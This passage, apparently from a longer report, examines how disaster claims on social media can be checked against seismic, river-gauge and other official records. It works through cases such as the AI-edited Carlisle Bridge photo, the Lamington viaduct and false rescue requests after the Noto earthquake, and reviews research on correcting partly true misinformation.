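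Checking claims was even harder on the first day, because the surveys didn't exist yet and the early official figures kept changing. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) went out ten minutes after the earthquake and gave a magnitude of 8.0. The next message, 42 minutes later, gave 8.7, and the Alaska center raised its figure to 8.8 about three hours after the earthquake. An increase of 0.8 in magnitude means about 16 times as much energy. NOAA calls such early underestimates common for very large earthquakes, so a post that gives 8.8 while the catalog still gives 8.0 doesn't deserve a "contradicted" rating.

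Forecasts can also mislead a check if they are treated as measurements. An early official bulletin, *Tsunami Bulletin Number 001* (2025), forecast waves of 5 to 10 meters at Petropavlovsk, the regional capital, and 0.3 to 1 meter at Severo-Kurilsk. The worst damage was at Severo-Kurilsk, and Dengler puts the water height in that area at 15 to 35 feet (roughly 5 to 11 meters). In a program that stored forecasts alongside measurements, the data would have appeared that morning to support a fake video of Petropavlovsk under water and to contradict a true report from the harbor at Severo-Kurilsk.

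### Joining posts to official data

In *A geographic approach for combining social media and authoritative data towards identifying useful information for disaster management* (2015), João Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues studied tweets with coordinates from the June 2013 flood on the River Elbe in Germany. They used water levels and terrain data to work out which areas had flooded badly, and found that tweets from within about 10 kilometers of those areas were much more likely to be about the flood. That helps emergency services find relevant messages among thousands of others. However, the study didn't measure whether the tweets were true, so a false rumor from a flooded district would rank as highly as a real call for help. The method also needs coordinates, which most posts lack.

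*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) compares social media posts with summaries from PAGER, the USGS system that estimates an earthquake's impact on people and buildings. The study used more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes. A language model first sorts each post by the kind of information it contains, such as damage to infrastructure. The model then receives the post's text, time and location with the PAGER summary for that location, and rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence from 0 to 100. A report of collapsed buildings where PAGER estimates weak shaking should get a low plausibility rating.

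Douglas and colleagues don't treat PAGER as the truth, and they want responders to recheck surprising posts before discarding them. This is sensible, since a weak building can fall in a town that shook only lightly. They ask whether the ratings vary and whether the resulting crisis reports change, but not whether the ratings are right. The method is also limited against anchored fabrications, because an invented school collapse in the worst-hit city fits the PAGER summary and should get a high plausibility rating. That summary also stays fixed for the whole event, although the best estimate an hour after an earthquake can differ greatly from the final one.

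Models can supply such expected details themselves. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) asked models to identify causes and effects from posts about disasters, and compared the results with expert reports from NOAA. Grok 4.3, which can search X directly, did best, and GPT-5.5 came close when given the posts. When the models had too little evidence, they filled in plausible causes from general knowledge. A checker built on such a model could confirm a false claim because it describes something floods often do.

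Several systems from 2025 and 2026 let language models fetch the measurements directly. *WaterCopilot* (Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the Limpopo River basin in southern Africa that answers questions in English, Portuguese or French by querying live databases of rainfall, river flow and reservoir levels. On an automated test, the assistant scored 0.80 out of 1 overall and 0.86 for the relevance of its answers. These scores measure helpfulness and don't show how often it would wrongly confirm a flood. The paper also lists slow database responses among the assistant's weaknesses, and cites a flood system called FLAI, which combines sensor data with social media posts and had over 75 percent fewer factual inconsistencies than general-purpose models.

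Choosing the right instrument is the step most likely to go wrong. *AQUAH* (2025), a system that sets up flood simulations, tested whether models could pick the correct river gauge from a map with competing tributaries. In ten attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4 chose it nine times, GPT-4o six times and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. This is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models also had trouble with a gauge just below a dam, which they should have rejected because the dam controls the flow there. A fact-checking program that reads the gauge on the wrong tributary could find low water and label a true warning "contradicted", citing an official number.

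One way to limit such errors is to use the model only to read the post, and fixed rules to compare its claims with the measurements. *Community HydroAgent* (2026), a flood-forecasting system that works from USGS gauges, publishes a program that anyone can use to replay the rules it applies in its first two steps. A fact-checking tool could do the same, so that people could see which gauge, hour and threshold produced the verdict.

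Models can also misread satellite images. In a test case from *DisasterAgent* (2026), a general model compared images from before and after a disaster and called the event a tsunami. It was actually an explosion that had destroyed a large warehouse but left the nearby roads and water unchanged. *DisasterAgent*, which has to tie its report to visible evidence, identified the event correctly. This is a single example chosen for the paper, so it shows that such errors can happen but is weak evidence of how often they do.

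### False alarms, gaps and forgeries

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the USGS early warning system, warned phones in California and Nevada of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, that had not happened. Graff (2025) reports in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that the alert reached people hundreds of miles away. The false earthquake also appeared on the USGS website, and at least one television station covered it, according to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster. The entry was removed at 8:20, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025).

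For up to 14 minutes, the official record listed an earthquake that never happened, so the whole procedure would have returned "supported". During that time, a Dayton resident who had felt nothing had more accurate information than the record provided.

Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) explains that the system needs data from at least four sensors, about 20 kilometers apart, before it sends an alert. In this case it had data from five. USGS (2026) found that three stations gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centers, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The four-sensor rule assumes that stations fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading at any moment. Four independent failures would then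 coincide once in a trillion moments. If a single fault with the same chance can knock out three stations together, only one more needs to fail, and the odds rise to one in a million. Editors who doubted the Pentagon explosion noticed a similar problem, that every report relied on the same photo.

KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* reports that a USGS geophysicist told reporters that day that the Nevada report was probably the agency's first completely false earthquake report. Several more followed less than four months later. SFist's *Another technical glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out* (2026) describes false entries of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 at several places in Northern California on a Monday night in March. The Sacramento Bee's earthquake bot published one of them, a magnitude 3.7 off the coast, and by the next day the USGS site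 no longer listed it. In a similar case in 2017, research on an old earthquake led software to report it as a current one. According to WSVN's *Fake quake report of major California temblor a false alarm*, the Los Angeles Times had to retract a story written by its program Quakebot.

Automatic entries carry a warning. A typical one, for a magnitude 1.8 event in USGS's *Recent Earthquakes in California and Nevada* (2026), states that a computer generated it and that no seismologist has reviewed it yet. A fact-checking program should treat an unreviewed entry as provisional and search again an hour later. It should also keep a copy of what it found, so that someone who honestly shared the Nevada alert at 8:10 isn't mistaken for a fabricator at 8:30.

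River gauges produce false readings too, often enough that *HydroGEM* (2025) trained a model to find anomalies in US and Canadian gauge records. A false spike in the raw data could support a rumor of a flood. A real flood can also carry the gauge away. If the gauge in the invented town had stopped at 5.4 meters, its last reading would show only that the river reached at least that height. That reading would neither support nor contradict a peak of 5.8 meters, but a program that took the highest recorded value as the peak would mark the true claim as false.

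Many places have no instruments. Along much of the Kamchatka coast, tsunami heights were measured afterwards from aerial photographs and by people with GPS receivers. A verdict of "not covered" should therefore be dated, because later evidence can change it. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a system that judges posts with pictures by the evidence available, illustrates this with a real aerial image of a flood. The image's caption was false all along, but the verdict on it could change once a source record identified the image as Mabi, in the Japanese city of Kurashiki, in July 2018.

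People also misread accurate records. *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Misinformation Management during Natural Disasters* (Komendantova and Erokhin, 2025) describes a map of expected flooding that the National Weather Service published during the crisis at California's Oroville Dam. The map covered all of Sacramento County, and many people took it for an evacuation order. Hurricane forecast maps have the opposite problem, since many people think they are safe if they live outside the cone that marks the storm's likely path.

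Finally, anyone can forge the record itself. The invented radar maps of September 2026 were crude, but most readers find satellite images harder to judge. In *Deep fake geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues showed that AI could redraw a neighborhood of Tacoma as a convincing satellite view with features of other cities. This matters because fact-checkers rely on satellite images, as Full Fact did with Black River Hospital. Checkers can avoid having to judge whether a posted image is genuine by downloading the scene for the same place and date from the satellite operator's own archive.

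## When instruments confirm the disaster but not the damage

Instrument records describe an event over an area. After an earthquake near Lancaster, in northwest England, on 3 December 2025, the British Geological Survey mapped 607 reports from people who felt it, using 5-kilometer squares. It estimated the strength of shaking only in squares where at least five people had replied. A false detail usually concerns something much smaller, such as a bridge, a street or a person under a collapsed house. An estimate for a whole square can't show which buildings in it are still standing.

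Seismometers don't narrow things down much further. The survey put the earthquake near Silverdale, on the coast, at a depth of 3 kilometers. According to Earthquake Tracker, a site that republishes USGS data, USGS put it near Carnforth, about 6 kilometers away, at a depth of 10 kilometers. The nearest station that USGS used was about 135 kilometers from the epicenter. The survey first announced a magnitude of 3.3 and now lists 3.2, while USGS gives 3.4. These differences are ordinary, and either record is excellent evidence that there was an earthquake.

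Anyone in Lancaster who had felt the shaking knew that already. For them, the likelihood ratio of the catalog entry, as evidence that the earthquake had broken a bridge, is

P(entry | earthquake, bridge broken) ÷ P(entry | earthquake, bridge intact)

The British Geological Survey's *Perth and Kinross tops the UK's earthquake activity charts for 2025* (2025) counts 309 British earthquakes up to mid-December, many too weak for people to notice. An 80-station network that detects earthquakes that weak would have detected this one whatever happened to the bridge. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, and so is their ratio.

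For somebody who hadn't heard of the earthquake, the catalog entry does make a broken bridge more likely, just as news of the overflowing river made the flooded street more likely in the earlier example. A program counts that evidence a second time if it matches the post "Earthquake wrecks railway bridge in Lancaster" with the catalog and returns "supported". It hasn't checked whether the bridge was wrecked, which is the only part of the post that could change what anybody does.

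### The picture of Carlisle Bridge

The earthquake struck at 23:23, when many people were in bed. Some told the survey it was like a lorry hitting the building, and one said they "thought the house was falling down". Coates (2025), in *'Powerful' late-night 3.3-magnitude earthquake rocks northwest England*, reports that people felt it across Lancashire and the southern Lake District.

A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster with part of it broken away. The bridge carries the main line between London and Glasgow. Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30, a little over an hour after the earthquake. Network Rail stopped all trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it.

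The engineers found nothing wrong. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that the line had fully reopened by 2 a.m. and that a BBC reporter at the bridge saw no damage. The stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*. Few passengers noticed, because the line mostly carries freight and sleeper trains at that hour, and sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time.

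Nobody has established who made the picture. PetaPixel calls it an AI-edited photo by a prankster. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's note from two weeks later, says only that people suspected AI and that nobody had verified the origin. There was no formal investigation, and the transport police weren't looking into it. Wilkins, in *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax*, reproduces the picture next to a real photo of the bridge from the same viewpoint, which fits the idea that somebody edited a genuine photo. If so, comparing the layout with the real place would have made this picture look more authentic, even though that method exposed the fake pictures of Black River Hospital and Trishuli Bazaar.

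Wilkins writes that officials took the picture at face value, but in *Railways*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Lord Hendy (2025) says Network Rail treated it like any other unsolicited and unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Under its protocol, staff slow or stop the trains and send someone to inspect, while checking the report against other evidence, including drivers' accounts, CCTV and the monitoring systems on some structures.

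An operator following that protocol would have stopped the trains whether or not its staff believed the picture. The stoppage is therefore not evidence that the picture fooled anyone at Network Rail, although accounts of the episode often treat it that way. The minister had an interest in making the response look orderly, but a sensible operator would also have done what he describes.

### Two questions for one seismic record

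A controller looking at the picture at 00:30 could have used the seismic record in two ways. The obvious one was to check whether there had been an earthquake. There had been one an hour earlier, only about 13 kilometers from the bridge, which made the picture more credible. The other was to ask whether an earthquake that weak could break a railway bridge. That was unlikely, which made the picture much less credible.

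The British Geological Survey's report says the largest earthquakes seen in Britain, of magnitude 5 to 6, can threaten buildings and infrastructure. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one a full magnitude lower, so a magnitude 5 releases roughly 500 times as much as the Lancashire earthquake. Britain has an earthquake of magnitude 5 only once every few decades, most recently in Lincolnshire in 2008.

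Magnitude measures an earthquake at its source, but damage to the bridge depends on how hard the ground shakes there, which seismologists describe with an intensity scale. The public reports that USGS collected after the Lancashire earthquake gave an intensity of 3.6. On the conversion USGS uses for its shaking maps, that corresponds to a peak acceleration of about 1.5 percent of gravity. The scale lists the expected damage as none at intensity 4 and light at intensity 6, which corresponds to a peak acceleration of about 12 percent of gravity, eight times as much.

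Engineers express the vulnerability of a particular kind of bridge as a fragility curve, which commonly has the form

P(damage) = Φ( ln(a ÷ m) ÷ β )

Here a is the peak acceleration at the bridge, m is the acceleration at which half of all such bridges would suffer the damage in question, β is how widely bridges vary, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For an invented bridge with m at 30 percent of gravity, β at 0.6 and a at 1.5 percent, the chance of damage is about 1 in 3 million. If the bridge were half as strong, with m at 15 percent, the chance would be about 1 in 16,000.

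That is a very large change for a modest mistake about the bridge, and nobody could check either figure by counting broken bridges. An old pier that a river has already weakened might do worse than either figure suggests. The calculation justifies strong doubt about a picture of a partial collapse, but it doesn't prove that the bridge was safe, and an instrument 135 kilometers away can't show whether a pier was already cracked.

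A fact-checker and a railway controller can reasonably respond to this doubt in different ways, because the fact-checker could have published within minutes that a collapse was very unlikely, while the controller had to decide whether to run the next train.

### When a tiny chance is enough to stop the trains

Stopping the trains costs an amount C whether or not the bridge is broken. Letting them run costs nothing if the bridge is sound, and an amount L if a train crashes. If p is the chance of damage bad enough to cause a crash, the expected loss from letting trains run is p × L. Stopping is then the cheaper choice when

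p > C ÷ L

Vehicle strikes on railway bridges give an idea of C because they also cause delays and inspections. Network Rail's *Mind the height* (2026) counts 1,706 such strikes in 2025/26, which caused 185,319 minutes of delay and cost about £13.25 million, including repairs, or about 109 minutes and £7,800 per strike. For a stop in the middle of the night, £10,000 is a plausible round figure.

The loss is a crash like the one at Glanrhyd, in Wales, in 1987. Four people died when a train fell from a collapsed bridge, as the chief inspector of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch recalls in its *Structural failure at Lamington viaduct* (2016). If the deaths, the injuries, the train and the closed line together count as £50 million, C ÷ L is 1 in 5,000, and a controller should stop the trains when the chance of a crash is higher than that.

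We also need a likelihood ratio for the picture. Suppose that if the bridge had partly collapsed, there was a 50% chance that a photo of it would have reached Network Rail before the next train, and that if the bridge was intact, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody would fake such a photo. The ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500. These figures are invented, as are the chances in the next table, except that the last row falls within the range of the fragility calculation.

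| What the controller knows | Chance of a crash before the picture | Chance after it | Expected loss if trains run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news of an earthquake | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | £2,500 |
| An earthquake of unknown strength | 1 in 100 | 83% | £42 million |
| An earthquake as weak as this one | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 | £25,000 |

In the last row, the controller has used the seismic record correctly and is 99.95 percent sure that the bridge is fine. Stopping the trains is still right, because the expected loss from running them is £25,000 and stopping them costs £10,000. A fabrication can therefore cause disruption even if nobody believes it. It only has to raise the estimated chance of damage above a threshold, which is very low when the possible loss is large.

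The controller in the middle row stops checking after confirming that there was an earthquake. This controller ends up nearly certain that the bridge has collapsed, and might call out ambulances or announce the damage to the public. Both controllers stop the trains, but only the one in the middle row would take these further steps, which spread the falsehood.

With these figures, the same picture on a night without an earthquake wouldn't have justified stopping the trains, so even a harmless tremor mattered. But that conclusion is fragile because it depends on the tremor making damage ten times as likely, and a flood or a lorry can also break a bridge when there is no earthquake.

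Whether to stop the trains also depends on the time of day and on how often a damaged bridge leads to a crash. In the morning rush, a stop might cost £100,000, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 500, so under the rule the trains would keep running. If only one damaged bridge in five brought down a train, the expected loss in the last row would fall to £5,000, too little to justify stopping. Hendy's answer includes no such calculation. An operator may well prefer to stop every time, since it can't estimate these chances at half past midnight. Slowing the trains is a cheaper compromise.

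Fakes also become less effective as they become more common. PetaPixel points out that anyone can now use a tool to make a bridge in a photo look as if it is falling down. If somebody did this after one in every 100 harmless tremors, the ratio would drop from 500 to 50 and the chance in the last row to 1 in 20,000, and a controller following the rule would ignore the picture. The controller would then also ignore a resident's photo of a real hole in the bridge.

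Whoever makes the picture pays none of the cost when misinformation shuts a rail line as a precaution. CMS asks who bears that cost but leaves the question open. Network Rail's statement named passengers and taxpayers.

### A viaduct that really was damaged

Ten years before the Lancaster picture, a flood badly damaged a bridge on the same main line, and the railway nearly failed to notice. RAIB's *Lamington viaduct* (2016) reconstructs the morning of 31 December 2015 almost minute by minute.

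A storm had filled the River Clyde in southern Scotland. The combined flow at two gauges upstream of the viaduct peaked on 30 December, at its highest since one of them began operating in 2004. Eighteen trains crossed the viaduct without incident between midnight and 07:28 the next morning, by which time the flow had fallen to about a sixth of its peak. The water had scoured away the riverbed under part of the central pier, but anyone who checked the gauges would have confirmed only an exceptional flood, and might have concluded that the danger had passed. Equipment for monitoring the water level at the viaduct itself existed but wasn't in use.

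| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:29 | A driver who has just crossed at 110 mph reports "a bit of a dip in the rail" |
| 07:51 | Two trains begin to cross, one after the other, at 10 mph; neither driver notices anything |
| 08:12 | Track staff arrive and inspect the line |
| 08:35 | The team leader tells the signaller that trains can run at normal speed |
| 08:40 | A train crosses at 110 mph, and the staff see its carriages move oddly |
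| 08:52 | After finding a stone block missing from the central pier, the staff close the line |

Recognizing the real damage at Lamington took 83 minutes, nearly as long as the roughly 90 minutes it took to rule out imaginary damage at Lancaster. The line at Lamington stayed closed for more than seven weeks. Nobody was hurt, although seven more trains crossed between the driver's report and the closure, one at 80 mph and another at 110. This suggests that a damaged bridge doesn't always cause a crash at once, which would lower the expected loss in the calculation above, but a single case is poor evidence of how often trains cross safely.

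The track staff first checked a joint in the rails that had needed attention before, which was a reasonable guess about the cause of the dip. They didn't know that the viaduct was on a list of structures vulnerable to scour, and their first verdict was wrong because the fault was in the pier, not the track. ORR, the rail regulator, found that Network Rail had failed to follow its own procedures, under which no passenger train should have crossed.

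Lamington is also the best argument for how Network Rail handled the Lancaster picture. If its staff had learned to dismiss weak reports, they might have dismissed the driver's remark about a dip, which described much less damage than the picture showed. The driver was a known employee with no reason to invent anything, so the remark deserved far more trust than an anonymous picture. A controller who judged the reports only by how dramatic they were would have ranked the picture above the remark.

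### Calls for help after the Noto earthquake

At Lancaster, the shaking was weak, which was a good reason to doubt the claimed damage. After a destructive earthquake, the same check can't settle whether a particular house fell, because the shaking was strong enough to bring down houses and the record doesn't show which ones.

On 1 January 2024, a powerful earthquake hit the Noto Peninsula in central Japan and destroyed many houses in the city of Wajima. That evening, posts on X said that the writer's family was trapped under a collapsed house and gave an address in the city. According to The Japan Times (2024), someone outside the region saw the posts and alerted the city government. Police went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured. In July, police arrested a 25-year-old company employee from Saitama, near Tokyo, who admitted writing the posts to get a lot of responses.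 Police sources said he had written about a dozen that day and had copied the address from a map on his phone.

Like the people who spread the dam rumor in Port Jervis, the person who alerted the city had good reason to pass the message on.

*False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*, an article on Nippon.com, reports how many rescue requests Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) found to be false. NICT collected 16,739 items of disaster information about the region from Japanese posts in the first 24 hours and used AI to pick out 1,091 rescue requests. It compared these with information about actual damage and judged 104 of them, about 10 percent, to be false. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes, it had found only one false request among 573.

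A program that checked these posts against an earthquake catalog would have confirmed the earthquake in all 1,091, so it would not have helped separate the 104 false requests from the rest (a likelihood ratio of 1). This is the closest the evidence comes to directly measuring the mismatch, since every post referred to the same real earthquake and the posts differed only in whether somebody was really trapped.

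The figure of 104 counts posts, and many of the false ones were copies of the same text, so there were probably far fewer false addresses. The institute also had to rely on damage reports, which are least complete in the first hours and in places that roads no longer reach. It could have classed a true request as false because the house was missing from the reports. The Japan Times describes one wasted trip, but there is no count of any others.

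The reason the share has risen so much since 2016 is fairly clear. A representative of the institute told Nippon.com that more accounts were posting copied or false content to gain views, for which X pays some users. A University of Tokyo professor, cited by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, estimated that about 90 percent of the accounts posting copies didn't normally use Japanese. *Disaster and Disinformation*, a review of a book by the former NHK announcer Hori Jun, quotes Hori's estimate that a few million views earn only about 10,000 yen, or well under $100. None of these sources attributes the false rescue requests to AI, and people could produce them by copying and pasting.

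The cost-and-loss rule works differently for rescuers, because a wasted trip takes time that other victims needed, so the harm from a false request depends on who was next on the list. Nine in ten requests were apparently genuine, so ignoring them all would have been much worse than answering them all. But a crew that can reach only one address before dark should compare the requests with each other. Suppose it has two, each describing one trapped person. One comes from an unknown account and has a 90 percent chance of being true, and the other is a neighbor's phone call with a 99 percent chance. If the crew is equally likely to save either person, it should respond to the neighbor's call first.

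False requests appeared again after the next big earthquake, a magnitude 7.1 shock that hit Kumamoto on 28 July 2026. *Fake News Spreads After Strong Earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan* (Seol, 2026) cites NHK on a post from that night by somebody who claimed to be buried alive. The post passed 300,000 views before a check showed that the address didn't exist. Some of the false Noto requests had also named districts that didn't exist. Anyone with a map can reject such posts in seconds, but seismometer readings can't expose them. The man from Saitama had copied a real address, so a map wouldn't have exposed his request.

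The July earthquake also led to false posts about a real explosion, which wrecked a large shopping mall near Kumamoto. Some claimed, without any evidence, that foreigners had planted explosives there, and others presented footage of a mall from the Noto earthquake as the scene. Confirming both the earthquake and the explosion would not have shown whether foreigners were responsible.

### What settles a local detail

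Area records can't establish the condition of a particular bridge or house, so someone has to get evidence from the site. The table lists the main ways to do this. The times for Lamington and Lancaster come from the events described above, and the time for sensors comes from Network Rail. The others are rough estimates.

| Means | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Map or address list | Seconds | Shows only that the place exists |
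| Cameras and impact sensors on the structure | Seconds | Few structures have them |
| CCTV nearby | Minutes | Darkness, a power cut or the wrong angle |
| New photo from a known person on the spot | Minutes, if someone is there | Shows only what is visible from outside |
| Drivers crossing slowly | 22 minutes at Lamington | Both drivers missed the damage |
| Staff sent to inspect | 43 minutes to arrive at Lamington; about 90 minutes to reopen the line at Lancaster | They may look for the wrong fault |
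| Archived street-level images | Minutes | Show the place before the disaster |

Sensors are the most promising of these for railways. Network Rail's *A vehicle hits a rail bridge every five hours* (2025) describes a trial at a bridge in Grantham that vehicles had struck 18 times in a year. Cameras and impact sensors there send video and data after a collision, so engineers can assess the bridge "within seconds" instead of waiting for somebody to reach it. Similar equipment on Carlisle Bridge might have cut the 90-minute Lancaster stoppage to a few minutes.

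Faster confirmation lowers C. If a check takes five minutes instead of 90 and costs £500 instead of £10,000, the threshold falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. The operator can then afford to check almost any report, and a fabricated one causes only five minutes of disruption. But a sensor built to detect a lorry's impact might not detect a pier losing its foundation, and Lamington had monitoring equipment that wasn't in use.

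A slow crossing by a train has the same limitation. At Lamington, a driver travelling at 110 mph noticed a dip in the track, but two drivers who later crossed the damaged viaduct at 10 mph felt nothing. A report of "nothing unusual" from a slow train is therefore little evidence against a small shift in the track. A driver with a good view could be much more useful in checking for a hole like the one in the Lancaster picture, though less so on a December night.

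A dated image can help only if the date is correct and falls after the disaster. Archived street-level photos help identify a place, but an old photo of an intact bridge can't show whether the bridge broke last night. A new photo can, if it comes from someone the checker can identify, such as the BBC's reporter at Lancaster. An anonymous photo of an intact bridge deserves as little trust as one of a broken bridge, because the same tool can add damage to an image or remove it.

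The quickest way to check a claim is often to ask the people responsible for whatever it describes. After an earthquake in Kumamoto in April 2016, a photo of a lion on a street corner spread on Twitter with the claim that it had escaped from the city's zoo. Users shared it more than 20,000 times within an hour. The zoo's staff could have checked within minutes whether a lion was missing, but according to the review of Hori's book, the earthquake had knocked the zoo's website offline. Frightened residents phoned in large numbers, and one wrote online that they were too terrified to leave home and evacuate. The story died down only two days later, when a local newspaper refuted it.

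## Whether corrections work on partly true falsehoods

The newspaper in Kumamoto could refute the story about the lion without making anyone doubt the earthquake. After other corrections, though, some readers reject the whole report, and others accept the correction but keep reasoning as if the false detail were true.

*Degrees of deception* (2023), a German experiment from July 2020, comes closest to testing whether a true part makes a falsehood harder to correct. Researchers gave 1,490 people two news articles about the pandemic, one on refugees arriving in Mannheim and one on runners. Each person read either accurate, partly false or completely false versions of both.

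| | Refugees | Runners |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | They arrived by bus and kept to the distancing rules | Nothing shows that runners are as dangerous as some people assume |
| **Partly false** | They couldn't keep to the rules and stood too close together | Two meters' distance from a runner isn't enough |
| **Completely false** | They held illegal parties with loud music and barbecues | Runners are "extremely dangerous" and easily infect people they pass |

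On a seven-point scale, people rated the partly false refugee article 0.53 points less credible than the accurate one, and the completely false article 1.55 points less credible. For the articles about runners, the gaps were 1.05 and 1.78. These figures probably exaggerate the effect on a typical reader. In the statistical model, the effect varies with people's existing attitudes, and the published gaps seem to apply to someone who scores zero on an attitude scale that starts at 1. For a reader with average attitudes, the same model gives gaps of about 0.1 and 0.5 for refugees, and 0.5 and 0.8 for runners. Such a reader would still find the partly false articles more credible than the completely false ones, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

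About half of the participants then read a fact-check of their articles. The table shows how much the fact-check changed their answers, compared with the answers of people who had read the accurate articles.

| | Partly false | Completely false |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees: how false the article seemed | +2.08 | +2.77 |
| Runners: how false the article seemed | +2.20 | +2.69 |
| Refugees: agreement with related statements | No effect | −0.79 |
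| Runners: agreement with related statements | No effect | −0.68 |

The fact-checks clearly worked on both kinds of article, though slightly better on the completely false ones. Part of that difference arose because one of the four questions was whether the message was "completely false", and a reader who fully understood the correction of a partly false article should have answered no.

The results are worse in the lower half of the table, where the fact-checks of partly false articles changed nothing, but this may not mean the corrections failed. The related statements were about what people would do or support, such as keeping a greater distance from migrants or suspending the reception of refugees, and the researchers merged statements about refugees and runners into one score. Everyone in the experiment read an article, so it is unclear whether the partly false ones had shifted these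 opinions and given the fact-checks anything to undo.

The words "completely false" also need care, because refugees really did arrive in Mannheim and the invented parties were attached to that event. Both false refugee articles were anchored fabrications that differed in how far the false detail strayed from what had happened. The experiment therefore doesn't compare fabrications about real events with fabrications about imaginary ones. After Hurricane Melissa, a similar comparison would be between a false report of a damaged school and a video of sharks in a hotel pool.

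Zhao and Tsang (2024), in *How People Process Different Types of Health Misinformation*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19 vaccines: people judged misused facts to be less false than fabrications. Both experiments used health claims, and the German one used written articles and gave the correction in the same session. On X, the first Community Note on an AI-made picture typically takes hours to appear. The safest conclusion for disasters is that people are somewhat slower to reject a modest false detail than an extravagant one. That fits the reasoning about the flooded street, where a plausible detail starts with a higher chance of being true.

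### "Half false" or "entirely false"

A fact-checker who finds one false claim in a mostly true story has to choose a verdict. Tsang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental study of the effectiveness of fact checks*, tested whether the choice matters. In 2019 they showed 511 people in Hong Kong the same news article, followed by a text debunking it. Depending on the version of the text, the verdict was half false, entirely false or absent, and the argument used either numbers or a narrative.

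Among people who disagreed with the article, numbers discredited it more effectively. There was also some evidence that corrections backfired in this group. A "half false" verdict left them with a more positive view of the issue than an "entirely false" one did, and Tsang and colleagues suggest that a less certain verdict can reduce the backfire.

This is a weak reason to prefer "half false" after a disaster. The advantage was in how people saw the issue, and people can view an issue more favorably without knowing which half of the article was wrong. Corrections also seem to backfire rarely. IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study* quotes a researcher who found no backfire in any of the four countries.

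### Why a correction needs a replacement

Psychologists have studied for decades why people keep using information they know has been withdrawn, a tendency called the continued influence effect. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which people read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that a closet had held paint cans and gas cylinders, and the twelfth said that the closet had actually been empty.

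About 30 percent of the readers still relied on the paint and gas when answering questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. Of this group, 97 percent could recall the correction, so forgetting doesn't explain why they did this.

A common explanation is that readers build a mental picture of an event as they read. Paint and gas explain the fumes, and a correction that removes them leaves the picture without a cause for the fire. Readers seem to prefer a complete picture with a discredited part to an incomplete one. In a later experiment, the correction also gave another cause, arson, and readers referred to the paint and gas no more often than people who had never been told about them.

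Such a clean result is unusual. Kan and colleagues ran three experiments of their own, which included a story about a minibus accident told in tweet-like messages. A replacement explanation reduced the effect every time, and adding a direct denial of the false claim sometimes removed it completely. On one measure, people whose correction had neither mentioned the false claim as often as people who had seen no correction.

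Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the mental picture idea more directly in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped chemicals, and then that there was no evidence against the company. After each report, Hey and colleagues asked participants about their understanding of the events. How much of the original story remained in their understanding largely explained how strongly they still blamed the company.

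Hey and colleagues also varied whether a credible journalist or a less credible blogger made each statement. Credibility mattered only if participants learned who was speaking before reading the statement. If the same holds after a disaster, a correction should name the engineer or hospital director before giving their finding. The results support the theory but don't settle it, because they also found effects it couldn't explain.

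Some disaster falsehoods have the same structure as the warehouse story. During the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020, some groups repeatedly claimed that arson had caused the fires. *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* cites this claim as a real example of the continued influence effect, since some people still believed it after others had debunked it. People also shared a clip of a jet bombing a dam as the cause of the Nepal flood. A correction can replace the jet with the glacier collapse that geologists thought was the probable cause.

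The fake picture of Carlisle Bridge combined a real cause, an earthquake, with an invented effect, a broken bridge. A correction that read only "There is no damage to this bridge" would leave readers with the earthquake as a ready cause of damage, and with the fact that the trains stopped, which a broken bridge would explain very well. A better correction would add that Network Rail stopped the trains because of the picture and that engineers then inspected the bridge.

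How well corrections work on partly true falsehoods has to be inferred, because the experiments mostly withdrew false causes. Kan and colleagues cite evidence that peripheral details are easier to correct than central ones, and one bridge is peripheral to an earthquake, so a false report that it broke may be easier to correct. But *Did he or didn’t he?*, a study of false accusations, considers the possibility that withdrawn information lingers only when it fits the rest of the story. A broken bridge fits an earthquake better than a shark in a hotel pool fits a hurricane, so the bridge report may be more likely to linger.

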